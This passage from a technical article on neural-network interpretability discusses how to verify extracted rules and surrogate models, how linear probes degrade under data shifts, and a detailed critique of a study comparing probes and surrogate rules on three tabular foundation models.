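2. They follow the proposed automaton and the rough one in parallel, looking for a string on which the two conflict.
3. They run the network on that string. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L\* uses the string to improve it. If the rough automaton is wrong, they split one of its regions in two.
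4. They repeat this until the two automata agree or time runs out.

Every counterexample is genuine, because the network has classified the string. The researchers compared this search with random sampling on networks trained to recognise balanced brackets among ordinary letters. For one of the networks, random sampling found two counterexamples in 400 seconds and produced an automaton that handled brackets nested two deep and agreed with the network on 87.12% of the training strings. The guided search found ten counterexamples, and its automaton handled brackets nested eight deep and agreed with the network on 99.98% of the strings.

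Random sampling did badly because the informative strings are rare. An alphabet of 26 letters and two brackets gives about 480 million six-character strings, and only one of them has properly closed brackets nested three deep.

The search also revealed mistakes in networks that had looked perfect. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no errors on 2,000 test strings, which limits its error rate to about 0.15% for strings of that kind. Within seconds, the search found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Half the test strings were valid addresses and the rest were altered versions of valid ones, so the test gave little information about other strings.

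A search like this can prove that two models differ but not that they are the same, because the rough automaton and the proposed one may share a mistake. In one experiment, the method accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly. The search can also fail to produce a usable surrogate. For the email network, the last automaton before time ran out had 134 states and agreed with the network on the training strings about as often as chance. The strings the search finds aren't a random sample, so their number can't be turned into a fidelity score.

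### Rules that match on every input

For some networks, we can prove that the rules match the network on every input. *NN2Rules* does this for networks whose inputs are all categories, such as colour or size. It relies on ReLUs, a common kind of hidden unit that outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, which means that its inputs fall into regions and the network computes a weighted sum within each one.

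The method's own example is a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. Let *r* be 1 for a red tomato and 0 for a yellow one, and let *b* be 1 for a medium or big tomato and 0 for a small one. The two hidden units then simplify to

*n*₁ = max(0, 3*r* + *b* − 3) and *n*₂ = max(0, *r* + *b* − 1),

and the network answers "ripe" if *n*₁ + *n*₂ is at least 1. For a yellow tomato both units are 0, whatever its size. For a red one both equal *b*. The network therefore answers "ripe" exactly when the tomato is red and not small. This rule has 100% fidelity on every possible tomato, so no choice of test set can lower its score.

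The drawback is that the lists of rules are long. The researchers applied the method to networks with just nine hidden units. They also tried keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training record, and the last three columns describe these shortened lists.

| Dataset | Possible inputs | Exact rules | Rules kept | Fidelity | Fidelity on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
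| income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

A list of 12,802 rules is too long for anyone to read, and 1,793 rules would be enough to list every distinct combination of features among the training records with a high income. The shortened list for incomes works well, but removing only 38 of the 280 rules for nursery admission lowers fidelity on the network's errors from 100% to 53.1%.

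The same problem affects surrogates learned from data. A simple version of TREPAN that used only the training records had a fidelity of 95.1% on the cars dataset, but only 38.5% on the cases the network got wrong. The second figure is imprecise because it represents 5 of 13 cases, but it illustrates how a surrogate can have high fidelity overall and very low fidelity on a small group of inputs.

With only 108,864 possible inputs, a computer can also take the simpler approach of running the network on all of them and comparing its outputs with those of any surrogate. If every output matches, the surrogate is certain to be faithful, whether it is a short list of rules or a long one. Decomposing the network becomes more useful when there are too many inputs to try.

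*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) converts ReLU networks with numerical inputs, which can take any value, into exact decision trees. Each branch tests whether one hidden unit is on, and once the state of every unit is known, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Two layers of five units allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of states. Many are impossible because their conditions contradict each other, and after removing those the researchers reported between about 10 and 282 rules, depending on the dataset. They also pruned the trees, so a tree that matches the network on every conceivable input may be larger. The number of combinations doubles with each extra unit and exceeds 10³⁰ for a network with 100 hidden units.

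The individual exact rules are also hard to read. For a network that decides whether a patch of an image shows skin, an ordinary decision tree gave the rule "blue above 92, green at most 157, red above 231". One of the exact rules consists of 11 inequalities, each involving a weighted sum of all three colours. The exact trees for this task averaged about 29 rules and the ordinary ones about 48, so counting rules alone would make the exact trees look simpler. The ordinary trees matched the network on about 92% of test cases.

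### Probes on changed data

Probes can also lose accuracy when the inputs change, even though the network stays the same. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained linear probes on four language models to detect whether an answer to a medical question is correct. They used 500 US medical exam questions from the MedQA collection, each with one right and one wrong answer. They trained the probes on questions in textbook style, then tested them with one kind of change at a time.

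The probes' AUC fell by about 0.10 on average when the questions were reworded as a patient, a doctor taking notes or someone chatting online might phrase them. It fell by only 0.03 on medical specialties absent from training, but it fell further on two other exam collections, by 0.12 on MMLU-medical and 0.21 on MedMCQA. AUC is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

The figures for style and exam collections aren't quite comparable. For each style, the researchers reported the layer that did best on that style's test questions, but for the other collections they kept the layer that did best on MedQA. This makes the drop for style look a little smaller. The ordering is still plausible, and a further test helps explain it. Mishra and colleagues rewrote some MedMCQA questions in MedQA's format and concluded that format wasn't the cause of the drop. They suspect that the probes partly learned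 how MedQA is put together. One possible clue is how its question writers choose wrong answers.

The activations can still contain the information when a probe's accuracy drops. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), probes for the correctness of a language model's answers did much worse on a new kind of task, but probes trained on that task could still do well. The activations contained the information in both cases, but they related to correctness differently. Similarly, if the loan network's age probe read only the income unit, it would be 90% accurate on applicants whose age and income usually coincide, but only 50% accurate in a population where the two are independent.

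A probe that scores well on the kind of data it was trained on can do worse than guessing on other data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports AUCs above 0.95 for probes of the language model Llama-3.3-70B when they were tested on the kind of data they were trained on. Probes trained on any one of five types of true and false statement also worked well on the other four. But a probe trained on one form of lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on statements of these five types. Guessing would give 0.5, so this probe tended to rank the statements the wrong way round, and reversing its scores would have given 0.72.

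Negation can easily produce such a reversal. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes for truth can fail on negated sentences, and that Marks and Tegmark suggested such probes track features that merely correlate with truth in the training data. For example, if the training data contain sentences like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", a probe could score 100% by detecting whether the two places usually appear together. The same probe would be wrong on every sentence if "not" were added to each one.

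### Checking a probe on every input

Exact extraction has a counterpart in probing when a program defines the property. A linear probe works like an output unit, so it can replace the network's output. The methods for ReLU networks would then produce exact rules for when the probe predicts "yes", and a researcher could compare these rules with the program's definition. If there are few possible inputs, testing them all is enough, as with the loan network's four combinations of income and age.

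A program can also label an unlimited number of inputs. For example, the nesting depth of a bracket sequence is easy to compute, so researchers could search for sequences on which a depth probe fails, much as Weiss and colleagues search for strings on which an automaton fails.

Most properties that researchers probe for have no such definition, so people have to judge case by case whether a medical answer is correct or a reply is sycophantic. Each reference answer for a surrogate requires only another run of the network, so 3,000 more are usually easy to get, while 3,000 more labels for a probe may take weeks of expert work. Random mistakes in the labels lower even a perfect probe's measured accuracy, so showing an error rate as low as 0.1% also requires labels that are at least that reliable.

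Replacing the annotators with a program would remove the cost of annotation, but it can also change the property being labelled. For example, a program might label a request as dangerous whenever it contains a word from a list. Even a proof that a probe matches this program on every input would not show how often the probe recognises dangerous requests that use none of those words.

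## Three networks for tabular data scored in both ways

Biloš and colleagues at Morgan Stanley applied probes, surrogate rules and interventions to the same three networks on the same 49 datasets, so their study lets readers check the two kinds of score against each other. The networks, TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra, predict one column of a table from the others. Their average accuracies are similar (85.4%, 86.4% and 86.0%), and Biloš and colleagues wanted to know whether the networks also reach their predictions in the same way.

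### Predicting from a table of labelled rows

Suppose a bank has a table of 1,000 past loans, with each borrower's income and age and whether they repaid. The bank would have to train an ordinary classifier on this table, but a tabular foundation model can use the table without any change to its weights, because its developers have already trained it on a very large number of artificial datasets. The bank gives it the whole table plus a row for a new applicant with the repayment column empty, and it returns a probability of repayment. The drawback is that every prediction requires a pass over the whole table, as *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) explains.

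TabPFNv2 treats every cell of the table as a separate token. Its 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, alternate between comparing rows within a column and comparing columns within a row. *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* (Ye, Liu and Chao, 2025) explains that the network fills the missing label's cell with a placeholder, such as the average of the known labels, and that a small output head turns the final activations at that cell into class probabilities.

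TabICLv2 compresses each row into a single list of numbers. It then adds the known labels and applies 12 more layers in which the rows attend to one another. Mitra works cell by cell, as TabPFNv2 does, but keeps the labels in a separate position and ignores the order of the columns.

### How early the answer is readable

The external label here is the class the network has to predict, so a probe measures how early in the network the answer becomes readable. Biloš and colleagues fitted a new linear probe for each dataset and layer. For TabICLv2, they also used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each row the most common label among the five labelled rows with the most similar activations.

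| After layer | TabPFNv2, linear probe | TabICLv2, five nearest rows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.7% | 82.4% |
| 4 | 52.2% | 83.5% |
| 8 | 46.7% | 84.7% |
| 9 | 78.0% | 84.9% |
| 10 | 79.8% | 85.5% |
| 11 | 60.2% | 85.6% |
| network's own output | 85.4% | 86.4% |

In TabPFNv2, probe accuracy jumps from 47% to 78% between layers 8 and 9. The jump persisted when Biloš and colleagues varied how strongly they penalised large probe weights. They conclude that classes become readable to a probe late and at a single layer in TabPFNv2, while they are readable throughout TabICLv2.

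The low scores in the early layers need another explanation. A linear probe can score 49.9% by ignoring the activations and always guessing the most common class. A score of 31% therefore means that what the probe learned from its training rows made its predictions on the test rows worse.

The likely cause is that the probes were trained on labelled rows and tested on unlabelled ones, as the study's main text describes, though an appendix describes a split among the labelled rows instead. A probe can learn to read the label directly from a labelled row's activations, but an unlabelled row has only the placeholder where the label would be. Ye and colleagues call the two kinds of activations "non-comparable" for this reason.

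Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, avoided the problem by probing only unlabelled rows. They also trained a separate output head for each layer of six tabular networks, including TabPFNv2, without changing the rest of the network. On 49 two-class tasks, these heads did well in early layers that the original head couldn't decode. The tasks were easier because they had only two classes, and the heads had far more training data than a probe fitted to one table. Even so, the jump at layer 9 may mark the point where labelled and unlabelled rows start to share a format, rather than where class information first appears.

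The high early scores for TabICLv2 also need to be compared with a baseline. The same nearest-neighbour method gets 77.2% on the raw table, without the network. The first layers raise this by about 5 points and the remaining layers by another 3.

Biloš and colleagues infer that the 12 later layers of TabICLv2, which hold about 95% of its parameters, add only marginal accuracy. But when they forced every row to attend equally to all the others in all 12 layers, accuracy fell by 29 points. Doing this in the first or last layer alone lowered it by at most about 2 points on average. A different classifier could get most of the answers from the early activations, but TabICLv2's output depends on what the later layers do together.

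### Original and retrained probes

After an intervention, a researcher can test the activations with the original (frozen) probe or train a new one. The frozen probe tests whether the property is still there in the same form, while a retrained probe tests whether it is there in any form that a probe of that kind can learn. If someone reversed the income unit in the invented loan network, so that it was on for low incomes, the frozen income probe would be wrong about every applicant and a retrained one would be right, while the network would approve exactly the people it used to refuse.

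Biloš and colleagues found a milder version of this in TabICLv2. They zeroed the block that compresses each row into one list of numbers, then measured accuracy at two places.

| Measure | Intact network | Block zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| network's own output | 86.4% | 58.3% |
| frozen probe, before the 12 later layers | 81.2% | 55.5% |
| retrained probe, before the 12 later layers | 81.2% | 75.2% |
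| frozen probe, last layer | 85.9% | 70.4% |
| retrained probe, last layer | 85.9% | 60.2% |

Before the later layers, the retrained probe loses only 6 points, while the frozen probe loses 26 and the network 28. Biloš and colleagues conclude that the information remains, but in a form that the later layers can't use. A probe score of 75.2% alone would have suggested that the network was performing much better than it was.

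The surviving information may be little more than the contents of the table, since the raw table alone is enough to reach 77.2%. "Can't read" is also slightly too strong, because the frozen probe reaches 70.4% at the last layer, well above the network's 58.3%. The later layers therefore pass on some information that the output head fails to use. The retrained probe does worse there than the frozen one, although it could in principle have learned the same weights, so its score is only a lower limit on what a linear probe could recover.

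The results for TabPFNv2 are mixed. Zeroing part of layer 9 lowered the frozen probe's accuracy by 33 points, but lowered a retrained probe's accuracy by only 6 on a smaller set of 11 datasets. This is consistent with a change in how class information is encoded. Zeroing the same part of layer 0 lowered the frozen probe's accuracy by 38 points and the retrained probe's by 48. Biloš and colleagues say that class information survives here too, because the retrained probe still beats chance, but a 48-point drop is weak support for that.

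### A vote, a class average and four requirements

The surrogate for TabPFNv2 is a weighted vote. At layer 9, each new row attends to the labelled rows with weights that add up to 1, and the rule gives each class the total weight of its rows:

vote for class *c* = sum of the attention weights on labelled rows of class *c*,

averaged over the layer's six attention heads, which each compute their own weights. If a loan applicant's row puts weights of 0.6 and 0.1 on two borrowers who repaid and 0.3 on one who defaulted, the vote for repayment is 0.7. Mitra's surrogate is a vote of the same kind.

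For TabICLv2, the rule averages the final activations of the labelled rows in each class to form a prototype, then assigns a new row to the class with the nearest prototype. Neither rule has weights of its own to fit, so neither can memorise labels the way a large probe can.

Both rules take activations as input, as probes do, but Biloš and colleagues judge them largely against the network's outputs (the bottom left of the table of four scores). Unlike a TREPAN tree, such a rule can't make a prediction until the network has run. It also refers to particular parts of the network, so researchers can test it by intervening on those parts.

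Biloš and colleagues call a rule faithful if it meets four requirements.

| Requirement | Error it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| correlation of at least 0.85 between the rule's probabilities and the network's | the rule picks the same class but misses how the network's confidence varies |
| accuracy within 3 percentage points of the network's | the rule resembles the network on average but fails on hard cases |
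| Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8 between the predicted classes | the rule is as accurate as the network but right about different rows |
| the rule still matches after an intervention that preserves only the parts it names | the rule tracks the network by relying on parts that it doesn't mention |

The study reports that the vote passes on 40 of the 49 datasets and the prototype rule on 43. According to an appendix, these counts cover only the correlation and the accuracy gap. The appendix gives the results for kappa and the intervention as ticks for whole groups of datasets.

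The vote's average accuracy is 80.4%, which is 5.0 points below the network's and outside the 3-point limit. Biloš and colleagues say that Mitra's rule falls short of the standard because its gap is 4.5 points, so TabPFNv2's rule also falls short by the same test. If 40 datasets each have a gap of at most 3 points and the average is 5.0, the other nine must average at least 14. The vote works worst on datasets with many classes. Its correlation with the network averages 0.93 on datasets with two classes and 0.80 on those with ten.

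Correlation ignores scale, so the rules can also meet the first requirement even when their confidence is badly wrong. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, was about 0.04 for both networks, 0.20 for the vote and 0.46 for the prototype rule. A rule that was right 85% of the time with an average confidence of 39% would have an error of about 0.46. A bank could use the prototype rule to predict TabICLv2's decisions, but not to estimate the risk TabICLv2 assigns to a loan.

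Biloš and colleagues describe their thresholds, a minimum correlation of 0.85 and a maximum gap of 3 points, as conventional, and they tested how much the choice matters. With looser thresholds of 0.80 and 5 points, the vote passes on 43 datasets and the prototype rule on 46. With stricter thresholds of 0.90 and 1 point, the vote passes on 32 and the prototype rule on 38. Most datasets pass either way, but nothing about the networks makes 0.85 or 3 points the right threshold.

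### Swapping the rules

If the two networks work differently, a rule that suits one should fail on the other. Biloš and colleagues tested this by applying each rule to the other network's activations. To apply the vote to TabICLv2, they used the layer with the most concentrated attention.

| Network | Rule | Rule accuracy | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | vote | 80.4% | 87.4% |
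| TabPFNv2 | prototype | 52.3% | 51.8% |
| TabICLv2 | vote | 47.0% | 49.6% |
| TabICLv2 | prototype | 85.4% | 92.2% |

Swapping the rules between TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 gives very poor accuracy and fidelity on both networks. The difference between the rules is smaller for Mitra, where the vote reaches 81.5% and the prototype rule 76.9%. The swaps are good evidence that the activations of TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 are arranged differently, which could not be inferred from the networks' nearly equal accuracies.

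They are weaker evidence that the vote captures what is particular to TabPFNv2. TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 agree on 93.4% of rows, so TabICLv2 is a more faithful surrogate for TabPFNv2 than the vote is. The vote also agrees with TabICLv2 on 86.2% of rows, almost as often as it does with TabPFNv2. Stanton and colleagues' control for distillation guards against this problem by checking whether a student agrees just as often with an independent teacher.

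TabPFNv2 and the other network disagree on 6.6% of rows. On all other rows, the vote matches both networks or neither, so the 1.2-point gap between its agreement with TabPFNv2 (87.4%) and with the other network (86.2%) must come entirely from the disagreements. The vote therefore matches TabPFNv2 in at most about 59% of the disagreements, or (6.6 + 1.2) / 2 = 3.9% of all rows. Most of its fidelity to TabPFNv2 comes from rows where both networks give the same answer.

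### A readout that fails on a network that works

Biloš and colleagues also fitted new linear classifiers to the networks' final activations. On TabICLv2, the classifier was 85.9% accurate, almost the same as the network. On TabPFNv2, it reached only 61.7%. Adding a hidden layer raised accuracy by less than 2 points on the datasets where they tried both. They conclude that TabPFNv2, unlike TabICLv2, doesn't arrange its classes in a way that a linear readout can use.

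But TabPFNv2's own output head, a small classifier with one hidden layer, reads its final activations and is right 85.4% of the time. The information must therefore be present in a form that such a classifier can use, even though the new classifiers did not extract it.

Labelled training rows may again be the reason. Ye and colleagues split the labelled rows into ten groups and hid the labels of one group at a time, so that the network processed that group's rows as new. A linear classifier on TabPFNv2's last layer then did slightly better than the network itself across 29 datasets, with an average rank of 2.45 against 3.12 (lower is better). *TabOmics* (2026), which presents a similar network for biological data, also hides labels this way.

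This casts doubt on the claim that TabPFNv2 has no good linear readout, but doesn't settle it, because the version without hidden labels ranked only a little lower, at 3.43, and ranks don't show how large the differences in accuracy were. The prototype rule has the same weakness, since it compares new rows with averages of labelled ones. The swap onto TabPFNv2 should therefore be repeated with hidden labels.

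A linear probe can also fail for other reasons. In the version of TabICLv2 that predicts numbers, the network's R² against the true values was 0.81, but a linear probe on the last layer scored −0.47. This probe was trained on unlabelled rows, so label leakage can't explain the low score. Biloš and colleagues attribute it to a nonlinear output head. Averaging the true values of the five labelled rows with the nearest activations in the same layer gave an R² of 0.58, so the activations did contain much of the information.

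### How much the interventions establish

Biloš and colleagues write that their rules are simple, testable descriptions of input-output behaviour, "not claims about internal computation". But elsewhere they say that the readout reveals "what each model actually computes" and that TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 use different algorithms.

Their interventions support more than a match in outputs. When they made TabPFNv2's attention uniform at layer 9, its accuracy on ten datasets fell from 87.4% to 48.8%, so the network needs the attention weights on which the vote relies. But zeroing one component of any single layer did even more damage, reducing average accuracy to 41.5%. The study describes layer 9's attention as "necessary but not sufficient".

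Meeting the intervention requirement means showing that the parts named in the rule are sufficient. To test this, one would keep the attention at layer 9, make it uniform everywhere else, and check whether the rule still matched the network. The appendix instead counts the damage from removing layer 9's attention as a pass, and for TabICLv2 it counts the failure of the swapped rule as one. Both tests are useful, but neither preserves only the parts named in the rule. Patching doesn't single out layer 9 either. Restoring the original activations at layer 0, 5 or 9 after a disruption fully recovered accuracy each time, as expected, because everything later in the network depends on them.

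Even a perfect vote would leave most of the computation unexplained, because it uses the attention weights without explaining how the network computes them. Distances between rows in the original table account for about 22% of the variation in those weights, and distances between the rows' activations at layer 8 account for about 48%. A rejected applicant who learned which past borrowers had the most weight would still not know why the network treated them as similar to the applicant.

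Biloš and colleagues also used the rules to predict how the networks would fail. One attack flipped the labels of the 15% of labelled rows with the largest number of close neighbours, which should corrupt a vote. Another replaced each value with its rank in its column, which keeps the order but not the distances that prototypes rely on. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, on 24 datasets, and includes results for a small ordinary network and for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

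| Attack | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Ordinary network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flipped labels | 3.9 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| ranks instead of values | 8.0 | 10.1 | 4.3 | 7.6 |

Biloš and colleagues emphasise that both attacks hurt the two tabular networks more than the ordinary one. But the flipped labels hurt XGBoost more than either tabular network, and the ranks hurt it nearly as much as they hurt TabPFNv2, although XGBoost uses neither a vote over similar rows nor prototypes. The result for ranks is odd, because a decision tree's splits depend mainly on the order of the values. The attack may have changed more than distances, for example by ranking the labelled and unlabelled rows separately. The predictions came true, but they don't distinguish the proposed rules from other ways of classifying a table.

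Building the vote into the network avoids part of this uncertainty. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the final prediction layer so that every prediction is a weighted average of the training labels. Their networks performed about as well as existing ones on 55 datasets. The vote needs no fidelity score because it is the network's actual last step, but the layers that produce the weights are as hard to interpret as before.

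The results of Biloš and colleagues also come from small tables, with between 150 and 2,000 rows and at most ten classes. On six of the larger tables, the rules matched the networks about as well with 1,500 labelled rows as with 1,000, but this is little evidence about tables with a million rows. Some fits were poor even at this size. On a two-class dataset about faults in steel plates, the vote agreed with TabPFNv2 on 74.5% of rows. A kappa of 0.8 requires 90% agreement even if the classes are balanced.

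The study left out newer versions of TabPFN because of their licences. According to *Closing the Context Gap* (2026), TabPFN-3 has 24 layers and uses one token per row instead of one per cell. In that respect it resembles TabICLv2 more than TabPFNv2, so the vote may not carry over to it.
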